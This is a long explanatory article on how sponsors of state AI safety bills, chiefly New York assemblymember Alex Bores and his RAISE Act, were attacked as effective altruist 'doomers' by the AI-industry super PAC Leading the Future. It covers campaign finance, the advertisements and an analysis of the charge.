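# The effective altruism charge against sponsors of state AI safety bills in the 2025–26 campaigns

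## Who attacked Alex Bores, and over what law?

Alex Bores is a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who ran for Congress in 2026 in New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12), in Manhattan. The district is so heavily Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides who wins the seat. In 2025 Bores had led the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, through the legislature. It set safety duties for the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. Leading the Future, a super PAC with money from AI investors and executives, then chose Bores as its first target. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future charged, among other things, that Bores belonged to a "doomer" network of effective altruists. Sponsors of AI safety bills in other states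 faced versions of the same charge.

Bores came to politics from the technology industry. *Politico*'s feature *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* describes his five years at the data company Palantir, a master's degree in computer science, some start-ups, and then a 2022 run for the Assembly in which he argued that somebody in Albany, the state capital, ought to know how technology works. In *The Nation*, Bores (2026) claims to be the first Democrat with a computer science degree to win any office in New York State.

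### Effective altruists and doomers

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers and students at Oxford, and much of its early work compared how many lives a given sum would save if spent on malaria nets or on something else. Some effective altruists then applied the same arithmetic to disasters that have not happened yet. If a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, lowering its probability by one percentage point would save about eighty million lives on average, before counting anyone not yet born. By this reasoning, AI safety ranks above nearly every other cause if advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe and few people are working to prevent it. Each step is open to dispute. Plenty of effective altruists doubt that the probability is anywhere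 near one per cent, that anybody knows how to lower it, or that guesses of this kind should outrank measured results, and they continue to give to global health.

Sam Bankman-Fried, effective altruism's best-known donor and worst embarrassment, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to the movement's causes until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Since then, a campaign consultant who links a candidate to effective altruism can also link that candidate to a famous felon, whatever the candidate thinks about AI.

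"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think advanced AI may cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. It can apply both to somebody who puts the chance at two per cent and wants companies to publish their test results and to somebody who thinks disaster nearly certain and wants all development to stop. Before the Bores campaign began, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and crypto, had criticised "AI doomers", according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The same article names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field, among the people whose warnings the new super PAC would try to counter. Effective altruists and people who fear an AI catastrophe overlap a good deal, but neither description implies the other. A computer scientist,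 for example, may fear AI without having any view on how to give money away.

### The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it

Bores sponsored the act in the Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, sponsored it in the State Senate. The printed Senate bill also lists two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo. Both houses passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, with amendments.

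The June text, set out in full in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied only to "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one "frontier model" and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A model counted as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computational operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its output, also counted if the computing cost more than $5 million. In practice the act covered a handful of companies and placed no obligations on ordinary start-ups or universities doing academic research.

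The rest of the text depends on the definition of "critical harm", which meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's frontier model. The harm also had to result either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model's own conduct. The model's conduct counted only if it occurred with no meaningful human intervention and would, if committed by a person, be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own conduct was a substantial factor, the outcome was foreseeable and reasonable precautions could have prevented it.

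Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would reduce the risk of critical harm, protect the model from theft and test for dangerous abilities. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions for material such as trade secrets, and send a copy to the state attorney general and the state's homeland security division. It also had to review the protocol every year and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It had 72 hours to report a "safety incident", such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) or a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attorney general could sue for up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later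 one, but private citizens gained no right to sue.

Most of that is paperwork. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, pointed out that many large developers had already promised to write safety plans, but no law required them to. One provision went further and forbade a large developer to release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Bellan (2025), in *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, reported that Bores had dropped a requirement for outside safety audits after the industry refused to accept it.

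The text of the act gives some support to reading it either as ordinary product safety or as a first step towards something more ambitious. It doesn't mention human extinction, and its threshold of a hundred casualties is far short of that; an accident at a chemical plant can cause as many. But its definition of critical harm includes a machine committing crimes with nobody in control of it, which is a small version of what people who fear extinction from AI worry about.

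### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and said its backers had committed more than $100 million. Two consultants run it: Zac Moffatt, who co-founded the Republican firm Targeted Victory, and Josh Vlasto, who once worked for the New York Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Its announced backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity.

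Despite the coalition's apparent breadth, four people had supplied about 99 per cent of the main committee's money by the end of March 2026. The committee had raised $75.5 million by then, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which draws on Federal Election Commission filings. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each, and the Brockmans $12.5 million each. Perplexity had given $100,000. The news outlet NOTUS found that Conway gave $500,000 and Lonsdale's company $250,000 to affiliated committees in late 2025.

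The group said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but NOTUS reported that the super PAC's filing for the year showed $50.3 million. Its affiliated super PACs added less than $1 million from other donors. The rest may have gone to the group's nonprofit side, where donors can stay anonymous, but public filings don't show whether it did.

The main committee, Leading the Future, funds affiliates with different audiences. Think Big addresses Democratic voters and paid for the advertising against Bores, while American Mission addresses Republicans. Each had received $20 million from Leading the Future by the end of June 2026. The split lets the same few donors tailor their message to each party's voters. According to the election-spending tracker of the newsletter Citation Needed, by mid-2026 the network had spent $7.2 million supporting Democrats, $9.3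 million supporting Republicans, $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans.

The third affiliate, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that runs issue advertisements. It does not have to name its donors, and it can mention candidates without reporting the advertisements as election spending if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". It had about $50 million on hand in August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

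The network wants preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Moffatt and Vlasto argue that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies down and help China, and that one national framework should replace it. Their concern about the patchwork is reasonable, but Congress had not passed a framework. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed in 2025 and the Senate removed. Overriding state laws without a federal framework to replace them would have left AI developers with fewer rules. Bores made roughly this argument to Bellan, saying that once Congress has solved the problem, it can tell the states to get out of the way. He also said that legislators in several states were trying to standardise their bills, which would shrink the patchwork without federal action.

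### The crypto model

Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, with which it shares Vlasto and a major donor, Andreessen Horowitz. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as amassing a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who want stricter rules, and giving to friends and possible friends in both parties. The advertisements need not discuss the industry. They can attack a candidate on whatever hurts most, because they are meant to warn other politicians, who know who paid and why. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours AI safety laws, told *Politico* that Leading the Future's real aim was to frighten legislators elsewhere, and that beating Bores was secondary. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argued that if Bores lost, future politicians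 would be less willing to pass AI laws.

Fairshake built its reputation in the 2024 elections. It spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, and Porter lost. Hannah Lang reported after the election that the crypto industry had spent more in Ohio than in any other race, to unseat Sherrod Brown, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Brown also lost, and Fairshake claimed credit. It also claimed that 91 per cent of its candidates had won that year.

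None of this proves that the money decided anything. Donald Trump carried Ohio by about eleven points on the day Brown lost, and a Democrat could easily have lost there without the crypto industry's spending. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes Fairshake's win rate to its practice of spreading small sums over candidates who are going to win anyway. In 2026 it backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite and in 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Brown ran again that year and won, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him. But Leading the Future was choosing its first target in the autumn of 2025, before the 2026 results, when a nervous legislator knew Fairshake for Brown's defeat.

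### The rival network

Crypto's critics had no comparable fund in 2024. In November 2025, two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set out to create one for critics of the AI industry. Their Public First network is structured much like its opponent. It includes a nonprofit called Public First Action, a super PAC called Public First, a Democratic arm called Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backed Bores, and a Republican arm called Defending Our Values PAC.

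Public First Action's best-known donor is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that neither gift may go towards influencing an election. The restriction is worth having, but a nonprofit whose education budget is covered by one donor can spend its other funds on elections. Public First Action did have other funds. It said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and it gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC that spring. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules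 that would suit its own business. Anthropic replies that the rules it supports would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself.

Both networks call for a federal framework, but they disagree about when it should replace state laws. Leading the Future wants one national standard in place of state laws, while the policy aims that Anthropic listed with its first gift include opposing preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Leading the Future therefore has reason to see a state law like the RAISE Act as an obstacle, while the other network can use it as leverage in negotiations over a federal one. This helps explain why a single House primary drew so much money. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores.

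### From the bill to the primary

- **12 June 2025:** Both houses of the New York legislature pass the RAISE Act, according to the bill history at PolicyRisk.
- **August 2025:** Leading the Future launches, naming New York among the first four states where it will work.
- **September 2025:** Jerry Nadler, who has represented Manhattan in Congress for decades, announces his retirement. Bores soon enters the race for the seat.
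- **17 November 2025:** News breaks that Leading the Future has made Bores its first target. Carson and Stewart launch Public First the same month.
- **December 2025:** Think Big begins its advertising with $118,350 against Bores, a sum that Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reported. Hochul signs the amended act on the 19th.
- **12 February 2026:** Anthropic announces its first gift to Public First Action.
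- **19 February 2026:** Public First's Democratic arm is spending $450,000 to support Bores, against $1.1 million from the other side so far, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).
- **23 June 2026:** Bores loses the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblymember who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

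## Where did the charge come from, and what does it argue?

Four years before the Manhattan primary, an effective altruist ran for Congress in Oregon with enormous financial backing from Sam Bankman-Fried. His rivals objected to the money, and he lost by a wide margin.

### The Oregon primary of 2022

Carrick Flynn had no political record when he entered the Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th congressional district. *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?* (VanderHart, 2022) describes his childhood in rural poverty, his degree from Yale Law School, and his later work at Oxford and at the Center for the Governance of AI, a British research group. But AI barely figured in his campaign. Flynn ran partly on preventing pandemics, which was also the declared cause of Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded by Bankman-Fried.

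Protect Our Future spent $11.4 million supporting Flynn, a record for one committee backing a candidate in a House primary, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022). Another super PAC, Justice Unites Us, existed to support Asian Americans in politics but spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. Protect Our Future supplied that money, and federal reporting rules let Justice Unites Us withhold its donor's name until after the vote. In the last days of the race, Protect Our Future spent more than $800,000 attacking Andrea Salinas, a state representative, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022).

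Flynn's links to effective altruism were public. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, once Flynn's boss at Oxford, had become a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. In February 2022 he urged readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to give Flynn the legal maximum, arguing that a seat in Congress could do more good than $50 million in donations. He wrote little about Oregon. Flynn's rivals could have used the post against him, but six of them instead signed a statement condemning House Majority PAC, a committee close to Nancy Pelosi, for spending about $1 million on Flynn. One of the six, Loretta Smith, attacked "dark money billionaires". A constituent called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds", according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*. Salinas won with 37 per cent of the vote to Flynn's 18.5.

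The race is poor evidence that the words "effective altruist" lose a candidate votes, because Flynn's opponents hardly used them. Flynn had also voted in only two of the previous 30 elections, which would have been awkward for any candidate. But after FTX collapsed six months later, people came to associate the movement's first big venture into electoral politics with a fraudster's money.

### The first fights over AI bills

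The charge against Bores has two versions, and both appear in outline in a June 2023 essay by Andreessen (2023), whose money later helped launch Leading the Future. The essay borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's observation that Baptists and bootleggers both favoured laws closing liquor shops on Sundays, the Baptists because they thought drinking sinful and the bootleggers because they wanted the customers. Andreessen's Baptists in AI are "naive ideologues" who sincerely fear disaster, and his bootleggers are "cynical operators" who stand to profit from regulation. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted his conclusion that the bootleggers win.

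The Baptists correspond to what can be called the ideology version of the charge: a bill's backers hold extreme beliefs about human extinction, so the bill is not ordinary consumer protection. The bootleggers correspond to the capture version, which says that effective altruist donors and Anthropic want rules that favour Anthropic. ("Regulatory capture" is the usual term for a company or industry bending regulation to its own advantage.)

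Some reporting supported the capture version by that autumn. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quoted at length from a *Politico* investigation of Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, a think tank. RAND received $5.5 million for work on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants, and in September 2023 he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. The blog complained that effective altruists were writing policy to suit Silicon Valley. Two years later, prominent Silicon Valley investors accused much the same network of trying to stifle their industry.

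In 2024, the ideology version found its first large target in California's Senate Bill 1047, which Scott Wiener wrote with support from the Center for AI Safety. *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, attacked that bill together with a federal draft by another group, the Center for AI Policy. The draft, which no member of Congress had sponsored, would have let a new agency shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months and made it a crime to sell or move a single covered chip without the right form. The article admitted that the California bill had milder terms, but called the mildness deceptive and presented both as products of one radical faction.

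*Reason*'s better argument was about the text of SB 1047. It objected that the bill made developers prove in advance that a model could never cause critical damage, which nobody can prove, and that a new state office would decide what counted as reasonable. Readers can check those objections against the bill. The argument that the bill shared an origin with another draft is weaker, because it treats the worst clauses of that draft, which no legislator had taken up, as evidence about a bill that did not contain them.

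By 2025 the vocabulary had reached centrist Democrats. In *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton divided the debate into "doomers" and "accelerationists" and advised lawmakers to join neither. Sexton added that not all effective altruists believe in doom, a qualification that campaign material rarely includes.

### Sacks and the billion dollars

David Sacks made both versions of the charge within about a month, while advising the White House on AI. In October 2025, after the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears of AI, Sacks replied that Anthropic was pursuing a strategy of regulatory capture, according to *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*. In November his target was the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his claim that a network of effective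 altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion in "propaganda money" to make Americans distrust AI.

The figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned that AI could cause human extinction. She traces much of their money to a few donors, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (through Open Philanthropy), along with Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Bankman-Fried. She concludes that the movement is "top down" and has no real grassroots.

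In Weiss-Blatt's post on X, the total passes $1 billion by including $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Two summaries of public data had left that money out and gave totals of $500 million and $883 million. Adding it raises them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Roughly half of the total is therefore money that one organisation received, mostly in a single gift of cryptocurrency from Buterin in 2021, which doesn't show how much was spent on propaganda. Much of the rest paid for research. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which is critical of the focus on extinction, puts Open Philanthropy's support for AI safety research at $336 million.

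The map is still useful because these donors do make up a recognisable sector. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly book chapter by Campos and Schiff, also describes it as an "ecosystem". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the landscape is "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. The fragmentation is partly deliberate. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says it advises other donors on their giving because a right-of-centre group, for example, benefits from funders who are visibly right of centre. Advising donors is far from commanding hundreds of organisations, but it makes a long list of separate funders weaker evidence of independence than it appears.

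Weiss-Blatt has also made a more personal accusation. Her Techdirt article, *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, argues that the movement's leaders used malaria nets to attract recruits they meant to convert to the cause of AI risk. It quotes embarrassing posts from old forum threads. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known figure warning of human extinction from AI, wrote that he valued the rest of effective altruism mainly for drawing people towards "the actual plot". Others advised keeping quiet about AI in public. This is decent evidence that some leading figures wanted a respectable front. It doesn't show that the people who gave money for malaria nets were insincere, and it has little bearing on a law such as the RAISE Act, whose text refers openly to mass casualties and machines acting without human control.

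### Did donors manufacture the public's worry?

Sacks's evidence that the money had changed public opinion was polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. But the two countries also differ in their press, their recent economic history and what people may feel free to tell a pollster. The gap cannot show which of these differences caused it, let alone that one group of donors did.

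There is better evidence for the weaker claim that donors are trying to influence what people think about AI. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, *TIME* and NBC News and pays their salaries, with money from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and similar funders. A *Washington Post* article reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer, *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, describes safety groups paying for YouTube videos. One of them, ControlAI, sponsored an episode of a popular science show that drew 1.8 million views.

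The timing doesn't fit the larger claim of mass propaganda, however. According to the *Inquirer*'s article, these donors spent most of the past decade and hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions, and only recently began appealing to ordinary viewers. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff who posts as lukeprog credits most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, and gives public argument a small part. That is some defence against the propaganda claim, but it is also close to an admission that the network matters in policy, which is what critics of the RAND grants were worried about.

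What worries the public about AI fits the claim even less well. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Adelstein made the same point to Roytburg, adding cheating and bias as examples of greater concerns. If the donors did spend a billion dollars on frightening Americans about extinction, the spending had little effect.

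### The ideology version, step by step

Reduced to its steps, the ideology version runs as follows:

1. Effective altruists back the bill, with money or advice or both.
2. Effective altruists believe that AI may wipe out humanity.
3. People who believe that will accept almost any measure to prevent it.
4. The bill is therefore a step towards extreme measures, however mild its text.

Whether effective altruists backed a particular bill or sponsor has to be checked case by case. The belief that AI could lead to human extinction doesn't set effective altruists apart, because many people who work on AI share it, though the odds they give vary enormously. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly said the same. According to Axios' *AI's extinction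 debate breaks containment* (2026), leading researchers routinely discuss odds of 10 or 20 per cent. These numbers are guesses, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific method for calculating them. One can reasonably dismiss them all, but it is harder to explain why the belief is extreme in someone who supports a disclosure law and unremarkable in an executive at OpenAI, whose president is among Leading the Future's largest donors.

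The argument depends mostly on the claim that people who believe in the danger will accept almost any remedy. *Reason* argues that anyone who considers extinction infinitely bad can justify anything that makes it slightly less likely. Some people come close to this description. Yudkowsky has called for airstrikes on rogue data centres, and the institute he founded wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Even if extinction is infinitely bad, though, an extreme measure has to reduce the danger overall, and bombing a foreign data centre might start a war. People with very similar fears therefore disagree about what to do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked mainly for laws that force companies to disclose what they are doing. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that this is dangerously naive, given that he expects "powerful AI" within a year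 or two. Knowing that someone holds such a belief doesn't tell a voter much about the bill, since the belief can lead one person to ask for published safety plans and another for airstrikes.

The conclusion then rests on who wrote the bill rather than on what it says. A legislator who thinks extinction from AI is nonsense may still want developers to report the theft of a dangerous model, as the RAISE Act required. Opponents have a fair point about what may come next. According to Transformer, Amodei himself argues that disclosure will produce the evidence for stricter laws later. Some supporters see such a bill as a beginning. But a legislature would still have to debate and pass the stricter law, and its opponents could attack it then for what it required.

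### The capture version, step by step

The capture version has a different chain of reasoning:

1. Donors who fund AI safety groups have also invested in Anthropic.
2. Anthropic and those groups support the same rules.
3. The rules would burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic.
4. The rules therefore serve Anthropic at the public's expense.

Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, according to the *Inquirer*'s article, and anyone weighing their policy views is entitled to know that. Anthropic and many safety groups also have broadly similar goals, though Transformer's criticism of Amodei suggests that they don't act as a single group.

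Whether the rules favour Anthropic depends on who bears the cost of complying. Regulation typically protects established companies when it imposes costs that a large firm can absorb and a newcomer cannot. Requiring a licence to develop AI would be the obvious example, and Sexton's memo opposes licensing for that reason. The RAISE Act required no licence, and its spending threshold exempted nearly every start-up but covered companies of Anthropic's size. Anthropic might still gain on OpenAI or Google if its paperwork were in better order than theirs. The ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk best supports the suspicion, because the word is open to interpretation and a company with a large safety staff may find it easier to argue that its model complies.

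Even if Anthropic did gain, the final step of the argument would not follow. A company that makes smoke alarms has an interest in a law requiring them, but the law may still save lives. A sensible legislator would distrust the company's estimate of the benefits and look for another one.

Criticism from inside effective altruism points to a different kind of capture. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that organisations meant to oversee AI companies may soon depend on money from people at Anthropic. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile account from August, expects well over $100 billion for philanthropy if the AI giants go public at prices above their latest valuations. An organisation funded by the staff of a company it oversees is likely to be too lenient. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told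 the *Washington Post* that many safety advocates risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. This form of capture would tend to produce laws that ask too little of AI companies, whereas Leading the Future's donors object that state laws are too burdensome.

### Fanatics or profiteers?

The two versions of the charge are hard to reconcile when they describe the same people. A fanatic who thinks frontier AI will kill everyone wants to stop every developer, including Anthropic. Someone trying to enrich Anthropic needs it to keep selling its models, and wants rules that cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic. These aims would produce different bills, so evidence for one version often weakens the other. In July 2026, for instance, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their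 own companies down. *Pirate Wires* presents them as frightened people about to become very rich. Fear explains the statement more easily than greed does, although a slowdown imposed on everyone could also protect whichever company was ahead.

Andreessen's distinction between Baptists and bootleggers lets an accuser keep both accusations by applying them to different people who want the same law. That is coherent, and such coalitions are common in politics, but the accuser must then say which kind of person a given sponsor is. One person can also have both motives. An investor might sincerely believe that the world is safer if Anthropic beats its rivals, and so support a policy that also benefits their investment. This is the most plausible and least dramatic form of the charge, because such a person is neither a fanatic nor a cynic and may not notice the conflict. The remedy would be to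 disclose the investment and have somebody else check the reasoning.

### When motives are fair evidence

A backer's motives matter most where the public has to take the backer's word. If a company reports that its secret tests reveal a new danger, or a donor's think tank estimates the cost of compliance, outsiders may be unable to check, and it is reasonable to ask who gains. Motives also matter when a law gives officials wide discretion. *Reason* predicted that "doomers" would staff the office that SB 1047 created. It offered no proof, but if the prediction had been right, those officials' beliefs would have affected how the law worked. The RAISE Act gave enforcement to the state attorney general, so the same worry applies less there.

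Motives matter much less when people can check a claim for themselves. Anyone can read what a bill requires, and those requirements don't change because a billionaire with strange opinions likes it. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) attacks effective altruists for holding that a stranger's child has the same moral claim as one's own. Many people will find that view repellent, or at least impossible to live by, but it has no bearing on whether a developer should publish a safety plan.

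The accusers have financial interests of their own. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported criticism of Sacks's holdings a month after the "Doomer Industrial Complex" posts. He has since left the White House and launched an AI super PAC. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz have also invested in AI companies. Their arguments against state laws could still be right. But if a financial interest is enough to discredit one side, it also discredits the other, and voters would have to judge the bill by its text.

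Voters in a primary choose someone who will vote on bills that nobody has written yet, so they can't judge a candidate by reading one law. It is fair for them to ask what a candidate believes about AI, but they learn more about that from the candidate's own statements and votes than from donors' opinions.

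## What did Leading the Future tell voters and reporters about Bores?

Leading the Future opened its campaign against Bores on 17 November 2025, seven months before the primary, with a statement to reporters. Bellan reported that Moffatt and Vlasto accused him of advancing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would handcuff the whole country's ability to lead on AI jobs and innovation. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* reports that they also called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic" state laws that would help China win the race for AI leadership.

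The published quotations from the statement don't mention effective altruism; the closest term is "ideological." Readers who had seen Sacks's posts about the "Doomer Industrial Complex" that month might have caught an allusion, but others would have read the word as ordinary political abuse. The rest was mostly the patchwork argument, which concerns who should regulate AI and doesn't depend on claims about anyone's beliefs.

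Bores admits the announcement rattled him at first, but he seemed delighted in public. At a workshop on AI and journalism in Washington the same day, he said he appreciated how straightforward the group was and that he basically forwarded its threats to his constituents. He also used the attack in a fundraising appeal, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move*.

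Some observers thought the super PAC had helped Bores. A columnist wrote in Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that it had missed its first target, since Bores had been far from the front of a crowded field. Nu Wexler, a communications consultant who has worked for Google and Facebook, agreed that the attention raised Bores above his rivals. But he told *Politico* that it would not be worth it if $2 million of hostile advertising followed and Bores lost.

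Before any advertisement appeared, Bores predicted that his opponents would avoid AI, because polls showed that the public wanted safety rules. He expected them to attack him on something voters already cared about. The first advertisement didn't fit his prediction, but most of what followed did.

### The December advertisement

Think Big's first advertisement, in December 2025, ran for 42 seconds and cost a little under $120,000. Think Big showed Bores's grim face against the state capitol in Albany, over ominous music, and warned that the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of rules that would "CRUSH innovation, cost New York jobs, and fail to keep people safe".

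Think Big's ad raised effective altruism by briefly showing a *New York Times* story from that month about a fundraiser for Governor Hochul, which Bores had co-hosted and "proponents of effective altruism" had attended. It then showed a picture of Sam Bankman-Fried in prison clothes and asked whether Bores and Bankman-Fried were "really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids". Vlasto seemed pleased with the effect, telling *Politico*, "I think I put him in an orange jumpsuit."

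The association takes three steps: Bores helped host a party, some of the guests believed in effective altruism, and a man now in prison for fraud had once given heavily to effective altruist causes. A viewer who had never heard of the movement would have had to work that out while a headline was briefly on screen. Most viewers who remembered anything probably remembered the jumpsuit, because it needs no explanation.

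The advertisement may have been meant for the governor's office as much as for Manhattan voters. It came out six months before the primary, an odd time to start persuading voters, but the RAISE Act was on Hochul's desk that month, amid rumours that she might water it down. The fundraiser in the headline was also hers. Vlasto gave a different reason, saying he wanted to present Bores as an "outlier" from a sensible bipartisan coalition that did not want state lawmakers meddling with AI. The spot may have run mainly online, since it lasted 42 seconds and television time is usually sold in blocks of 15 or 30.

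At the same time, Leading the Future spent more than $700,000 supporting Chris Gober, a conservative lawyer running for Congress in Texas, about six times what it spent on the Bores ad. Vlasto described the pair as a contrast over policy. The Gober ad did not mention AI.

### Palantir and deportations

In late January 2026, Think Big switched its advertising to Bores's former employer, Palantir, which has a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. In a new 30-second advertisement, it told viewers that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". Think Big had already spent $326,000 showing it on television and online, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). That was nearly three times the cost of the December advertisement.

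Federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis, and most of the Democrats running in NY-12, including Bores, wanted to abolish the agency. Vlasto did not claim that the issue was related to AI policy. He told *Politico* that it would be potent in a Democratic primary and that his group would run whatever campaign was most effective. Adam Billen of Encode AI thought the two advertisements worked as a sequence. In his view, politicians learned from the December one how Bores had offended the industry, and from the January one what would happen to anyone who did the same.

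Bores worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019 and helped lead its partnerships with the federal government for nearly a year and a half of that time. His employment overlapped with the ICE contract. He says he never worked on it, refused to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract he did work on, and left because of what the company was doing for ICE. City & State observed that the controversy had begun well before he left. His campaign said the software in a 2018 patent with his name on it read loan records from big banks for the Justice Department. Nothing in this account supports the claim that Bores personally built technology for deportations, although he drew a salary from a company that supplied it.

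Bores's campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter to Think Big and to the television stations, alleging "false and defamatory statements". It had some reason to write to the stations, because American broadcasters may not censor a candidate's advertisements but can refuse a super PAC's, and they risk a defamation suit if they air a false one from a super PAC. The letter also complained that Think Big had bought the time too late on a Friday for stations to pull the advertisement over the weekend. Lupe Todd-Medina, a Democratic strategist speaking about such letters in general, told City & State that campaigns send them when they think an attack has gone beyond gamesmanship into "outright lying".

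Vlasto's answer to the letter is the clearest early use of the doomer charge. He accused Bores of hypocrisy over Palantir and demanded that he disclose his whole record there, including his pay. He also said that Bores wanted to hand AI oversight to Albany bureaucrats "to appease his ideologically motivated doomer supporters". At the time, Manhattan's television viewers were hearing that Bores had helped to deport people, while reporters were also hearing the doomer charge.

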